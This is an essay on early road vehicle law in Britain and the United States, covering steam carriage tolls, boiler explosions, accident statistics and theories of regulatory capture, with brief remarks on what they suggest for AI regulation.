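# Early Motor Vehicle Regulation: Public Safety, Incumbent Interests and the Lessons for AI Rules

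## Precaution, capture and how to tell them apart

Between about 1830 and 1940, governments in Britain, the United States and elsewhere wrote the first laws for self-propelled vehicles on ordinary roads. They set tolls and speed limits, required number plates and driving licences, banned cars from some places, settled who paid for accidents, and limited who could run a bus or a truck. In the popular story about one of these laws, Britain made a man with a red flag walk ahead of every car, supposedly for safety but really to protect the railways and horse-drawn coaches, and so crippled its own motor industry.

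Writers on technology policy still cite the story but draw different morals from it. A *Times* column of September 2025, reprinted by the website Human Progress, treats the Locomotive Act of 1865 as a law for incumbents, meaning businesses already established in a market that a new technology threatens. It argues that the carriage and rail lobbies backed the Act with safety as their excuse, and that politicians who would restrict driverless cars and AI are repeating the mistake. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, presents the flag as a classic case of the precautionary principle, the idea that lawmakers should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it.

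Precaution and capture are separate charges and need separate evidence. Precaution means restricting an activity because of a harm that people fear or have only partly measured. Capture means a private interest obtains or shapes a public rule to serve itself. A law can be too timid without being captured, or captured and still fairly sensible. The record of the early road laws is more mixed than the proverb, and interpreting it requires some theory of where rules come from.

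### Where rules come from

For much of the twentieth century, most economists viewed regulation favourably. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays, traces that view to the British economist Cecil Pigou. On this public-interest account, government steps in when a market fails because one firm has a monopoly, buyers cannot judge what they are buying, or an activity harms people who have no say in it. Economists call that last kind of harm an externality, and it is common on roads. If a steam engine frightens a passing horse into a ditch, the rider may be injured while the engine's owner gets the benefit of the journey. A speed limit shifts some of the burden back to the owner. If this account is right, rules should appear where there are harms, and the harms should then shrink.

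In 1971, George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* posed a major challenge to the view that regulation exists to protect the public. He and Claire Friedland had already studied the regulation of electricity companies and found no sign that it lowered prices for consumers. To explain why such regulation existed and lasted, Stigler argued that an industry, "as a rule", acquires the regulation it lives under, and that the regulation runs mainly for the industry's benefit.

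The argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can try to use that power by asking for cash, for barriers against new rivals, for measures that hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or help complementary ones, or for fixed prices. Cash would attract new firms to the industry, and they would share it. Stigler pointed to American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but new refiners could not dilute the benefit of the quotas.

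In Stigler's account, the public puts up with this because each voter loses too little to find out about it. A few firms with a great deal at stake do find out, and they can offer a political party votes and money. The third use of state power matters most for the history of roads, since a railway that could not get trucks banned might still welcome a low limit on their weight. Stigler tested this possibility on state truck laws of the early 1930s.

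Stigler overstated the case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" and concedes that large industries do not get everything they want. But they add that his claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" is easy to refute. Industries fought the American consumer and environmental laws of the 1970s and lost. Within a decade or so, Congress and the regulators had also dismantled controls on airlines, trucking and natural gas, the sort of barrier that incumbents, in Stigler's theory, secure for themselves. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended the theory, suggests in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues that the origin of a rule should be considered separately from its later operation. He argues that industries often resist a new regulation, perhaps more often than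 not, and then take a leading part in running it. So the people who pushed a road law through Parliament may not be the ones who shaped it ten years later.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how a rule can have both honest and self-interested backers. When Yandle went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in trimming them. His example was the law that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for it on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, welcomed a day without legal competition. The two groups didn't need to meet, and politicians could cite the Baptists in public while accepting the bootleggers' help in private.

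Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added the point that makes the idea useful to a historian. Bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care only about its principle. A bootlegger wants a ban on legal sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would not help him because he needs customers who drink.

### What profit proves, and what danger proves

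Showing that someone gained from a regulation is not enough to show that it was written for their benefit. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for those who gained will always find someone. His objection applies to Stigler's 1975 advice to deduce the real intentions behind a policy from its actual effects.

American drug regulation shows how misleading it can be to infer that firms sponsored a rule because they benefit from it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays Peltzman's observation that large, established firms bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do. Yet the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in the essays that Lancieri and colleagues collected, reports that the incumbents who stood to gain most from the drug laws of 1938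 and 1962 fought them hard. Carpenter also describes how incumbents can gain an advantage without lobbying, because a regulator has more data on old firms than on new ones and reasonably trusts the old firms sooner.

A sponsor who lobbies for profit may still be asking for a good law. In the same collection, Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, gives the example of companies that already fit a safety device and want the government to make their competitors fit it too. Their motive is commercial, but that does not affect whether the mandate makes people better off, which depends on its cost and the number of injuries it prevents. Car makers strenuously opposed the 2014 American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles, which was projected to cost more than $600 million a year.

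Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out the most careful standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They apply the standard to an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that it did, but the letter contains only a forecast by a man with a stake in the outcome.

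This standard is very demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it will miss some real cases of capture. They doubt that the evidence of industry intent is complete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not admitted a single new trunk airline since 1938. In the 1830s or the 1860s, private agreements might have left no written record, so capture will often be impossible to prove, and the lack of proof should not be taken to show that there was none.

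A rule that addresses a real hazard can still serve industry interests. Smoke from coal-fired power stations harms people, but by Yandle's account the 1977 American clean air law dealt with it by requiring expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired plant, even those that burned clean coal. This detail of a law that environmental groups sincerely supported benefited producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because it removed much of the reason to buy cleaner western coal. Such rules also tend to be stricter for new plants than for old ones, which protects whoever built first.

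Capture can also leave a rule too weak. In what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, a legislature means to protect the public, but the regulated industry gets the protection watered down. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the captured rule than with none, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced wholesale. This distinction matters in current debates over technology. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for one technology, AI included, tend to entrench the largest firms, and that courts applying general law to harms as they arise usually do better. If most capture is weak, a lobby's influence on a rule is a reason to amend it, and the case for leaving the field to the courts has to rest on other grounds.

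### Four questions for any rule

Four questions put these points to work on a particular law.

1. Who sponsored it? Petitions, testimony and votes can show who wanted a rule and who fought it, but they cannot show that the rule was a bad one.
2. What harm was known? Accidents and complaints from before the law passed can show that legislators had a reason to act, though not that they acted for that reason.
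3. Did its terms fit the harm? Terms that burden a rival and miss the danger point towards a bootlegger, but ignorance and haste produce bad drafting too.
4. What followed for safety and for rivals? Figures on accidents and trade can show who was better off afterwards; they cannot reveal what anyone intended, or what would have happened without the rule.

The third question is often the most useful for old laws, because statutes survive when lobbyists' letters do not. It still needs care. Yandle noticed that officials like simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce and leave few decisions to get wrong. A flat speed limit that makes no allowance for a wide, empty road may therefore reflect what a village constable could enforce with a watch, rather than capture. The second and third questions also have to be asked about the machines on the road when the law was passed, since those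 changed a great deal.

### The vehicles, and who stood to lose

| Period | Vehicle | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1820s and 1830s | Steam carriage | A steam-driven passenger vehicle for ordinary roads, tried mainly in Britain |
| From the 1850s | Traction engine | A heavy, slow steam vehicle for hauling loads or driving farm machinery; British law called it a "locomotive" |
| From 1885 | Petrol car | A light vehicle with an internal combustion engine, at first a rich person's purchase |
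| From about 1910 | Mass motoring | Cheap cars in large numbers, followed by motor buses and trucks |

Steam carriages competed directly with coach owners for passengers. They also worried the turnpike trusts, local bodies that Parliament had empowered to charge tolls and maintain roads. The trusts had to repair the damage heavy vehicles did, but they also earned tolls from them. Railways spread from the 1830s and took most of the long-distance coach traffic, and with it much of the trusts' income. So by the time traction engines appeared, railways were the established way to travel.

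The traction engine's obvious opponents were people with horses. A carter could lose haulage work to it, and anyone riding or driving past could lose control of a frightened animal. One person might therefore have both a commercial and a safety grievance, and might not have separated them, which makes it hard to count how many opponents were "Baptists" (sincere safety advocates) and how many were "bootleggers" (people protecting their trade). Farmers also had mixed interests, since many kept horses and many hired contractors who brought steam ploughs from farm to farm. Anyone who blames railway companies for the restrictions, as the popular story does, has to explain why they would have feared a slow engine on its way to plough a field.

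Petrol cars arrived twenty years after the Act of 1865, so those who wanted the flag rule had other vehicles in mind. The early cars were few and expensive. They threatened trades that depended on horses, such as carriage building and stable keeping, more than the railways. They also raised dust and alarmed pedestrians who had no commercial stake in the matter.

Mass motoring changed that. From 1914 American cities filled with jitneys, private cars that carried passengers along a route for a small fare. They often ran on the same streets as the electric streetcars, whose owners had invested in rails they could not move. Trucks began to take freight from the railways, starting with the short hauls and small loads where they competed best. By then car makers and motorists' clubs also had the money and members to ask legislatures for the rules they wanted.

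## How dangerous early motor vehicles were

Whether a toll or a speed limit fitted its purpose depends on what damage the vehicles were doing when lawmakers wrote it. Steam carriages, traction engines and petrol cars did harm in four main ways: their boilers could burst, they frightened horses, they wore out roads, and they ran into people. Nineteenth-century complaints were mostly about the first three. After 1900 collisions came to far outweigh the rest, and governments built up national figures only for collisions.

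### Boiler explosions

In April 1834 a fleet of steam carriages designed by the engineer John Scott Russell began running between Glasgow and Paisley. *John Scott Russell*, an extract from Fletcher's 1891 history of steam on the roads, describes an hourly service that covered the seven miles in 40 to 45 minutes. The coaches had seats for 26 and often carried 30 or 40.

On 29 July one of them blew up. According to *Scotland*, a news report in The Spectator of 9 August, the carriage had just topped a hill and was running through loose stone, recently spread on the road, when its right-hand wheel gave way. The carriage dropped, the boiler burst, and the steam blew out the bottom of the carriage. All twelve passengers were injured, and six had died by the time the paper went to press. Fletcher later counted five dead, as did Stamp's *Those magnificent men* (1997), while *Birmingham Steam Buses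 1824-1910*, a thread on a local history forum, has "at least four". The toll was probably five or six, and anyone who quoted more in debate was exaggerating.

People disagreed about the cause from the first week, so opponents of steam could cite the crash as proof of danger and supporters could cite it as proof of sabotage. The managers said that the spokes broke and the weight of the carriage fell on the boiler; others alleged that the wheel was rotten. The company blamed the road trustees. By Fletcher's account, the trustees had twice tried to stop the coaches by covering the road in thick loose stone, which also damaged ordinary carriages and drove heavy carts onto a longer route. Russell and his partner sued for £10,000, and the outcome is unknown. Meanwhile the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, ordered the coaches off the road.

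Builders knew that boilers burst and designed against it. Russell held his copper boiler together with 1,300 thin stays, expecting the weakest to snap under too much pressure and let the water out before the boiler exploded. This guarded against excess steam, but not against a carriage landing on the boiler. Walter Hancock, who ran steam buses in London, divided his boiler into thin separate chambers. He argued in *Narrative of Twelve Years' Experiments* that the worst possible failure was one chamber rupturing, with a fifteenth or a twentieth of the force of the whole boiler. Yet his ten-seat bus, the *Infant*, came to its end in an explosion, according to Princeton University's *The Inconvenience of a Blow Up* (2012).

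Supporters could overstate their case too. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, Lord Radnor told the Lords in 1836 that Goldsworthy Gurney's steam carriages had run without any accident. But around 1830 the boiler of a Gurney carriage had exploded at a Glasgow barracks and severely injured two people. Gurney had left instructions that nobody should use the carriage, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry.

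Steam carriages ran too few miles for Parliament to judge how dangerous they were from the records of either the Paisley service or Gurney's carriages. If a coach left each end of the Paisley road every hour for twelve hours a day, the service ran about 20,000 miles in its four months. The five deaths in the Paisley crash would then give a death rate per mile several hundred times that of American cars in 1913. But that rate rests on a single accident and would have been zero if the wheel had held. Gurney's carriages covered 4,000 miles between Gloucester and Cheltenham in 1831 with 3,000 passengers, according to an account given to the Commons and recorded in Hansard, and Radnor knew of no accident among them.

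### Frightened horses

Nobody counted the people hurt when horses shied at engines, but Hansard records MPs speaking of such accidents. In 1831 one said he had witnessed several, and in 1883 another called them frequent after a traction engine frightened the horses of an excursion party in Derbyshire.

The risk came from motor vehicles and horses meeting on the roads. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) points out that horses had minds of their own and that crowded streets were full of things to startle them. A bolting horse could trample a bystander or overturn a carriage, even if the engine or car that startled it never touched anyone. Later statistics sorted accidents by type of vehicle, so a clerk could easily have recorded a carriage overturned by horses bolting from a car as a horse-drawn accident. The tables may therefore understate the harm that motor vehicles did, by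 an amount that nobody can now determine.

This danger also disappeared as horses left the streets. Morris reports that traffic counts in New York showed more cars than horses for the first time in 1912. A sensible rule to protect horses could therefore be pointless thirty years later.

### Worn roads and dust

Complaints about road damage are as old as the vehicles. In the 1831 debate Stuart Wortley argued that steam carriages did more injury to roads than other carriages and should pay more, because they ran on eight wheels instead of four. This was a poor reason, since a load on eight wheels presses less on any one spot than the same load on four. Weight was what mattered, so the complaint was much stronger against traction engines, which were heavier. When the Commons debated the Locomotive Act in 1865, an MP named Greenwood objected that many country roads were very narrow and could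 not stand the wear, according to Hansard. Bridges were a more serious worry, because a bridge may break suddenly under a single load, while a road wears down gradually.

Road wear, unlike the other harms, had a price. Turnpike trusts or local ratepayers paid for the stone and labour to repair it, and in principle the engine's owner could have paid instead. A charge in proportion to the damage would fit the harm, but a ban or a charge far above the cost of repair would need some other justification.

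Dust was one of the leading complaints of the 1900s, and it came partly from road wear. Most country roads were made of broken stone bound with finer stone and water. Fast rubber tyres pulled the finer stone loose and threw it into the air, which weakened the road and spread dust over houses, gardens and people on foot. Those who breathed the dust were seldom in the car. Slower cars raised less of it, so speed limits in villages were more reasonable than they look from accident figures alone, because official tables attributed no deaths to dust.

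Towns were already dusty before cars arrived. Morris writes that in dry weather horse manure turned to powder that choked pedestrians and coated buildings. Asphalt and tar largely eliminated road dust, but horses slipped on the smooth paving. Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business, Continued* notes that motorists wanted asphalt or concrete, while brick and stone gave horses better footing. Disputes over paving, like those over speed, could set one group's safety against another's.

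### Collisions, and who counted them

The first pedestrian known to have been killed by a car in Britain was Bridget Driscoll, who was hit by a car giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in London in August 1896. In September 1899 an electric taxi in New York fatally struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar. For years afterwards legislators had little more evidence than cases like these. In October 1906 an MP asked the government about public feeling over "numerous fatal accidents" involving motor vehicles, but neither his question nor the reply in Hansard (1906) included any figures.

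Britain began counting road accidents soon after. The Home Office published figures for the last eight months of 1908, and White, in *Early road accident investigation*, dates the request for an annual return to 1909. The police supplied the numbers, divided by type of vehicle but without the causes of the accidents. Nobody attempted a national analysis of the causes of fatal accidents until 1933, and in 1939 the transport minister told an MP that the annual statistics still did not give causes (Hansard, 1939).

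The early totals are also hard to compare because the returns counted fatal accidents until 1926 and people killed from that year, as the Home Secretary explained in Hansard (1932). This is why UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* begins the national series in 1926. The growth is still clear. Motor vehicles and trams accounted for 1,085 deaths in the United Kingdom in 1912 and 1,375 in 1913, according to Hansard (1914). The total for all street traffic in Great Britain was 2,768 in 1922, according to the New Zealand newspaper Evening Post (1924). It reached 4,886 in 1926 and 7,305 in 1930, then fell to 6,691 in 1931. Police also recorded 177,895 people injured in 1930.

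Britain had roughly 1.7 million licensed motor vehicles in 1926 and 2.3 million in 1930. Based on these counts, road deaths per 10,000 vehicles rose slightly, from about 29 to about 32. No mileage series exists for Britain in those years, and no rate can be calculated before 1908 because there are no national death figures.

The American record is longer. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists deaths, registered vehicles and miles driven for every year from 1900.

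| Year | Deaths | Registered vehicles | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 36 | 8,000 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| 1905 | 252 | 78,800 | 32.0 | 26.0 |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 312,000 | 37.6 | 45.3 |
| 1913 | 4,079 | 1.26 million | 32.4 | 39.8 |
| 1920 | 12,155 | 9.24 million | 13.2 | 25.5 |
| 1926 | 22,194 | 22.2 million | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 26.7 million | 11.7 | 15.1 |
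| 1934 | 34,240 | 25.3 million | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| 1935 | 34,494 | 26.5 million | 13.0 | 15.1 |

The early mileage figures are doubtful. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first estimate of miles driven to 1923, so the earlier ones must be retrospective. The table implies that the average car went 12,500 miles in 1900, twice the average for 1926 and more than an American vehicle covers today. Cars in 1900 broke down often and had few good roads. If they went a third as far, the death rate per mile was three times the table's figure and has fallen by more since then than the table shows.

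The National Safety Council puts the 1923 death rate at 18.65 per 100 million miles, while the Federal Highway Administration puts it at 21.02. Legislators who voted on speed limits before then had no rate per mile to cite, but a rate per vehicle was possible wherever states registered cars.

### A true figure for each side

The records for 1913 and 1926 could support opposite conclusions about how dangerous motor vehicles were, depending on whether one compared total deaths or deaths per vehicle. Total deaths are the number of vehicles multiplied by the deaths per vehicle.

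- In 1913, 4,079 deaths among 1,258,060 vehicles came to 32.4 for every 10,000 vehicles.
- In 1926, 22,194 deaths among 22,200,150 vehicles came to 10.0 for every 10,000.

Between 1913 and 1926, deaths per vehicle fell by 69 per cent, but there were 17.6 times as many vehicles, so about 5.4 times as many people died. A car makers' association could truthfully say that a car had become far less likely to kill someone, and that the 1926 toll would have been 72,000 at the 1913 rate. But the streets had become much more dangerous for pedestrians such as children walking to school. By the National Safety Council's figures, the risk to each person, whether or not they owned a car, kept rising until 1937, when it peaked at 30.8 deaths per 100,000 people.

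The rate per vehicle was also less dependable than it seemed. It rose by 36 per cent between 1926 and 1934 because the average vehicle's annual mileage grew by about a third, while deaths per mile hardly changed. Judging by deaths per vehicle would therefore have made it look as if safety had improved by 1926 and then seriously declined by 1934.

These rates cannot explain why the toll per vehicle fell so far before 1926. Roads, brakes, traffic rules and the habits of drivers and pedestrians were all changing at the same time, so it is hard to credit or blame a particular law.

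### Horses in the same streets

The horse traffic that cars replaced also killed people. Morris reports that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900. Motor vehicles killed 36 people in the whole United States that year. He calculates that New York's death rate per head from horse traffic was about 75 per cent higher than its rate from cars in 2003. Writers who defend the early car often repeat such comparisons.

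Morris's article has a reading list but no notes, so it doesn't show where the figure of 200 came from. The list leads to the historians Clay McShane and Joel Tarr, whose book *The Horse in the City* also describes an appalling toll. When *miles per oat* (2008), a critic's blog post, questioned how dangerous horses really were, McShane replied in the comments that the book's data were for deaths and came from the annual reports of the New York City Board of Health. The main causes were kicks and bites, with an occasional runaway. The records always attributed a death to the larger party, so the death of a drunk who walked into a wagon's path counted against the horse.

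The historian Ann Norton Greene doubted that wagons moving at two to five miles an hour were dramatically more dangerous than cars and trucks moving at ten to forty. McShane replied that a horse can kill by kicking while standing still, which weakens her argument. His reply also weakens the comparison with cars, because a kick is not a traffic collision and some of the victims may have worked with horses. The rule about the larger object would count against cars as well, so it does not by itself explain a high figure for horses.

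A bigger problem is that Morris compares the horses of 1900 with the cars of 2003, while the people writing motor laws had to deal with the cars of their own time. His Chicago figures allow a fairer comparison. He reports 16.9 horse-related deaths per 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles there in 1916, nearly seven times the city's rate per car in 1997. Chicago Public Library gives 46,662 horse-drawn vehicles for 1916, which implies about 79 deaths. The national rate for motor vehicles that year was 21.5 per 10,000, so the typical car was somewhat deadlier than a Chicago wagon. A comparison by distance might favour the car, which could cover more ground in a day, but nobody measured how far the wagons went.

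Accident counts also omit most of the harm horses did to public health. Flies bred in manure and carried disease, and Morris cites studies that trace outbreaks of typhoid and infant diarrhoea to surges in the fly population. There is no reliable total for the resulting deaths, but the car helped to end them by replacing horses in cities.

British returns are the best place to compare the two, because the same police forces counted both.

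| Period and place | Motor vehicles | Trams | Horse-drawn vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 1908, England and Wales (fatal accidents) | 248 | 69 | 429 |
| 1913, London (deaths) | 377 | 58 | 161 |
| January to June 1914, London (deaths) | 168 | 15 | 55 |

The 1908 figures in Commercial Motor's *Motorbus Fatalities* show that horse-drawn vehicles caused far more deaths than motor vehicles, which were still a small part of traffic. By 1913, motor vehicles in London, where they were most common, caused more than twice as many deaths as horse-drawn vehicles. According to a written answer in Hansard (1914), motor buses killed 190 people in London, more than all horse-drawn vehicles together. Horse-drawn commercial vehicles killed 148, more than the 83 killed by private cars.

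## Road tolls against steam carriages, 1831 to 1861

In the 1830s steam carriages had to pay tolls on the same roads as the horse coaches they were meant to replace, and local people set those tolls. Turnpike trusts ran most of the main roads. Their trustees were usually landowners, magistrates and other leading men of the district, and they could charge only the tolls that Parliament allowed. A trust that wanted new powers petitioned for a local Act, which named its roads, listed a toll for each kind of traffic and normally lasted 21 years. Such a bill could pass quickly. According to GSIA, Gloucestershire's industrial archaeology society, one for the Tewkesbury road in the 1720s went from third reading to royal assent in thirteen days.

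Trusts had a financial interest in who used their roads. The trust for the road between Gloucester and Cheltenham rented out its tolls to contractors, who paid a fixed sum and kept what they collected at the gates from coaches and private carriages. VCH Gloucestershire's *Communications*, a draft chapter of the Victoria County History, shows the rent rising from £162 a year in 1778 to almost £1,600 in 1825 as Cheltenham grew into a fashionable spa.

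Turnpike trustees could shut out steam carriages without asking for a ban, by adding a clause to their next bill that put steam vehicles in a separate class with a prohibitive toll. Few MPs read local bills closely. In July 1831 the radical MP Joseph Hume told the Commons that it could not have meant to pass the steam clauses it had just approved, and he wanted an officer to check private bills for burdens of this kind, according to Hansard. A later Commons committee counted more than 50 private bills passed in 1831 that put prohibitive tolls on steam carriages, according to Grace's Guide.

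The size of a toll is some evidence of its purpose. Trustees who wanted money for repairs would have set tolls that steam operators could afford, because a toll that drives a vehicle off the road raises no money.

### Gurney and Dance on the Gloucester road

Goldsworthy Gurney, a Cornish medical man and chemist, patented a steam carriage in 1825 and drove one from London to Bath and back in 1829. He then contracted with people who wanted to run his carriages commercially. One of them, Sir Charles Dance, began a service between Gloucester and Cheltenham in February 1831. His three carriages made four runs a day and covered the nine miles in just under an hour.

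James Stone, who worked on the service, wrote to Gurney that he had charged less than half the horse-coach fare for three months. His letter, reprinted in Songs from the Age of Steam, names farmers, coach proprietors, coachmen, stable boys and the old ladies of Cheltenham as opponents. He complained that whenever a carriage ran a few minutes late, people reported that it had blown up or broken down. The horse coaches cut their fares to compete, and in May a newspaper reported that every coach on the road now charged one shilling, down from four.

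The service ended after about four months. According to an article in a Victorian magazine, now in Dickens Journals Online, "somebody" laid rough stones so thickly on part of the road that they disabled the machinery. Francis Maceroni, who owned a steam carriage, wrote in 1836 that the district's squires and magistrates had covered a long stretch with loose gravel a foot deep, for no good reason. Trustees mended roads by spreading broken stone, so a fresh layer alone was not suspicious. The evidence for sabotage is the layer's depth and timing, and the fullest account of both comes from Maceroni, who had a grievance. John Scott Russell's company made the same complaint about the Paisley road three years after the service ended, which lends the claim some support.

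Maceroni also blamed a new toll of £2 on each steam journey, against two shillings for a horse-drawn carriage. Dance's carriages could not have paid it. Supporters reported 3,000 passengers and 4,000 miles to Parliament, or about seven passengers a trip. Even at two shillings each, roughly the most that Stone's letter allows, they would have brought in less than 14 shillings. But the toll may never have applied to this road. The Victoria County History lists no Act of 1831 for the Gloucester road's own trust, only one for the separate trust that ran other roads out of Cheltenham. According to the later committee, Gurney's contractors suspended their services while he petitioned Parliament, so the threat of such tolls may have been enough to stop them.

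### The tolls and the case for them

Gurney gave the Commons four examples of the tolls in the new Acts. A pound was twenty shillings (s), and a shilling was twelve pence (d).

| Road | Steam carriage | Horse coach | Steam toll as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool to Prescot | £2 8s | 4s | 12 |
| Bathgate | £1 7s 1d | 5s | 5.4 |
| "Ashburnham" (probably Ashburton) to Totnes | £2 | 3s | 13.3 |
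| Teignmouth to Dawlish | 12s | 2s | 6 |

Gurney chose these examples to support his petition, so they were probably among the worst. Not every bill was hostile. In August 1831 the Commons debated a general bill for Scottish tolls, and its sponsor, Sir George Clerk, said it used a scale Gurney had suggested. Another MP reported that Gurney thought the scale very fair. Hansard records that Dixon, the member for Glasgow, replied that Gurney's approval did not extend to heavy goods, which would pay three times as much by steam.

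There was also a fair argument for charging steam carriages something extra, because stagecoach owners paid a heavy duty to the government and steam carriages paid none. Sir M. W. Ridley made this point in July 1831, though he called it preposterous to propose a toll of 11 shillings for steam carriages when horse carriages paid two. His argument supports a modest difference in charges, although a national tax would have been a better way to impose it than a toll that went to a local trust.

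### The committee of 1831

The Commons appointed a select committee, which heard from engineers and steam carriage proprietors. The Northampton Mercury printed the committee's report in instalments that December under the title *Rail Roads and Steam-Carriages*.

The committee held that a toll should raise just enough to repay the cost of making a road and keep it in repair. It saw only two possible grounds for charging steam carriages more. The first was that they might carry so many people that fewer vehicles would pass the gates, leaving a trust short of income. The committee saw no reason to expect this yet, but thought steam would before long be common enough for trusts' debts to count in the calculation. The second ground was that steam carriages did more damage to the road.

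The key witness on road damage was an engineer named Macneill, who had run long experiments on the subject. He estimated that the feet of the horses pulling a fast coach did about three times as much harm as its wheels, and that the difference grew with speed. Thomas Telford and John McAdam, the best-known road builders of the day, agreed that horses' feet did more damage than wheels. All three thought that a steam carriage weighing as much as a coach and its horses together would wear the road much less, provided its tyres were wide enough. Wide tyres also suited steam carriage operators because the carriages needed grip to push themselves along, whereas coach owners wanted narrow tyres to reduce friction.

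Some trusts set the toll by the number of wheels. The committee objected that this penalised carriages with more wheels, the less harmful design.

The committee ended its report with nine findings. It found that steam carriages could average ten miles an hour, carry more than fourteen passengers and climb hills safely. It expected them to become quicker and cheaper than horse coaches and to wear the roads less, but found that the tolls in some Acts would keep them off several lines of road. It also judged them "perfectly safe for passengers", a judgement that looked much weaker after the Paisley boiler explosion of 1834. It dismissed complaints about frightened horses as greatly exaggerated, largely on the word of people who travelled in the carriages.

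The committee admitted that its view of road wear rested more on theory, and on what might be "interested evidence", than on practical experience. It therefore advised against any permanent rule in favour of steam and recommended that Parliament suspend the unfavourable tolls for three years. During that time, a small steam carriage would pay the same toll as a carriage with two horses, and a larger one the same as a coach with four. Slow goods vehicles would pay one horse's toll for each ton of load. The trial would have given the trusts evidence of any damage steam carriages did to the roads.

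### The Lords, the coach owners and the price of oats

The Commons passed a bill to alter the tolls, but the Lords rejected it. Meanwhile, in 1832, the government asked Parliament to charge railways and steam carriages the kind of duty that stagecoaches already paid. Because the proposal was a tax, the affected interests spoke more openly about it than they did about local toll bills.

Colonel Sibthorp opposed exempting steam on behalf of his farming constituents, who he said would suffer from it. Sir Charles Burrell spoke for the stagecoach owners and called it unjust to ruin one class of proprietors for the benefit of another. Thirteen days earlier he had argued that fairness required the tax and that steam carriages, a term that then covered trains as well, were very dangerous. In Yandle's terms, that earlier speech combined the bootleggers' argument with the Baptists'. An amendment to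 exempt steam carriages on ordinary roads lost by 48 votes to 2, according to Hansard. The tax itself is poor evidence of capture, because ministers wanted to replace revenue that railways were taking from the coaches, and they promised to charge steam no more on roads than on rails.

Sir William Molesworth, who presented another petition for Gurney in April 1834, blamed farmers for the tolls. He said they reasoned that steam would replace horses and cause "a proportionate diminution in the demand for oats", which would ruin farmers and lower rents. The motive is plausible because landowners sat in both Houses and on the boards of trusts, and Stone's letter and Sibthorp's speech both support it. But Molesworth was ridiculing his opponents, not quoting them, and Hansard records no farmer or trustee giving this reason for a particular toll.

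In 1836 a new Steam Carriages Tolls Bill reached the Lords. The Marquess of Salisbury asked for a select committee to hear witnesses about "the interests of certain persons". When the Earl of Radnor, who had charge of the bill, resisted, Salisbury said that the public needed protection against accidents. He may well have meant both reasons, since the Paisley explosion had happened only two years earlier, though the change looks suspicious. Horse owners were not the only people with interests at stake, as Lord Lyndhurst had presented a petition against the bill from a patentee whose rival steam carriage had a bigger boiler than one clause would have allowed. Hansard shows that the Lords sent the bill to a select committee. Prohibitive tolls were still on the statute book in 1861.

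### Whether the tolls killed the steam carriage

Gurney ran out of money by the spring of 1832 and auctioned his remaining business assets. A Commons committee later put his losses at more than £200,000 and recommended extending his patent or paying him at least £5,000 of public money. It blamed the Acts of 1831 for ruining a business that would otherwise have been profitable. Many later writers have agreed that the tolls destroyed the steam carriage, so the case is a standard example of incumbents suppressing a technology.

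The claim that the business was profitable is doubtful. Molesworth told the Commons that Dance's service made a profit at half the normal fare, but its accounts show heavy losses, according to *Technological Failures in the History of Capitalism*, a paper for the Business History Conference. They are the only accounts that survive for an actual steam carriage line.

The paper blames the losses on gross mismanagement, with needlessly high spending on labour and maintenance. After adding missing items to several early estimates of running costs, it concludes that a well-run company could have carried passengers for about two-thirds of what stagecoaches cost. Witnesses in 1831 had expected a larger saving, of between half and two-thirds, but this one would still have been a strong commercial advantage. If the estimate is right, steam carriages could have covered their costs, and the tolls are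 a more convincing explanation of their failure. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *Dead Ends in the History of Technology*, gives a more mixed verdict, blaming the inventors' poor management as well as the turnpike trusts.

The historian F. T. Evans attributes the maintenance bills more to technical faults than to bad management. Even a sympathetic contemporary, the science writer Dionysius Lardner, described serious faults in *Locomotive Engines on Turnpike Roads*. By his figures, a road surface obstructed rolling at least twenty times as much as an iron rail, so a road engine needed more power for the same load and yet had to be lighter. Builders met both demands by making high-pressure steam in narrow tubes, which soon filled with mineral scale. Gurney first flushed the tubes with acid, which ordinary workmen could not do reliably. He then switched to scraping them out, which took a labourer half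 a day every two to four weeks.

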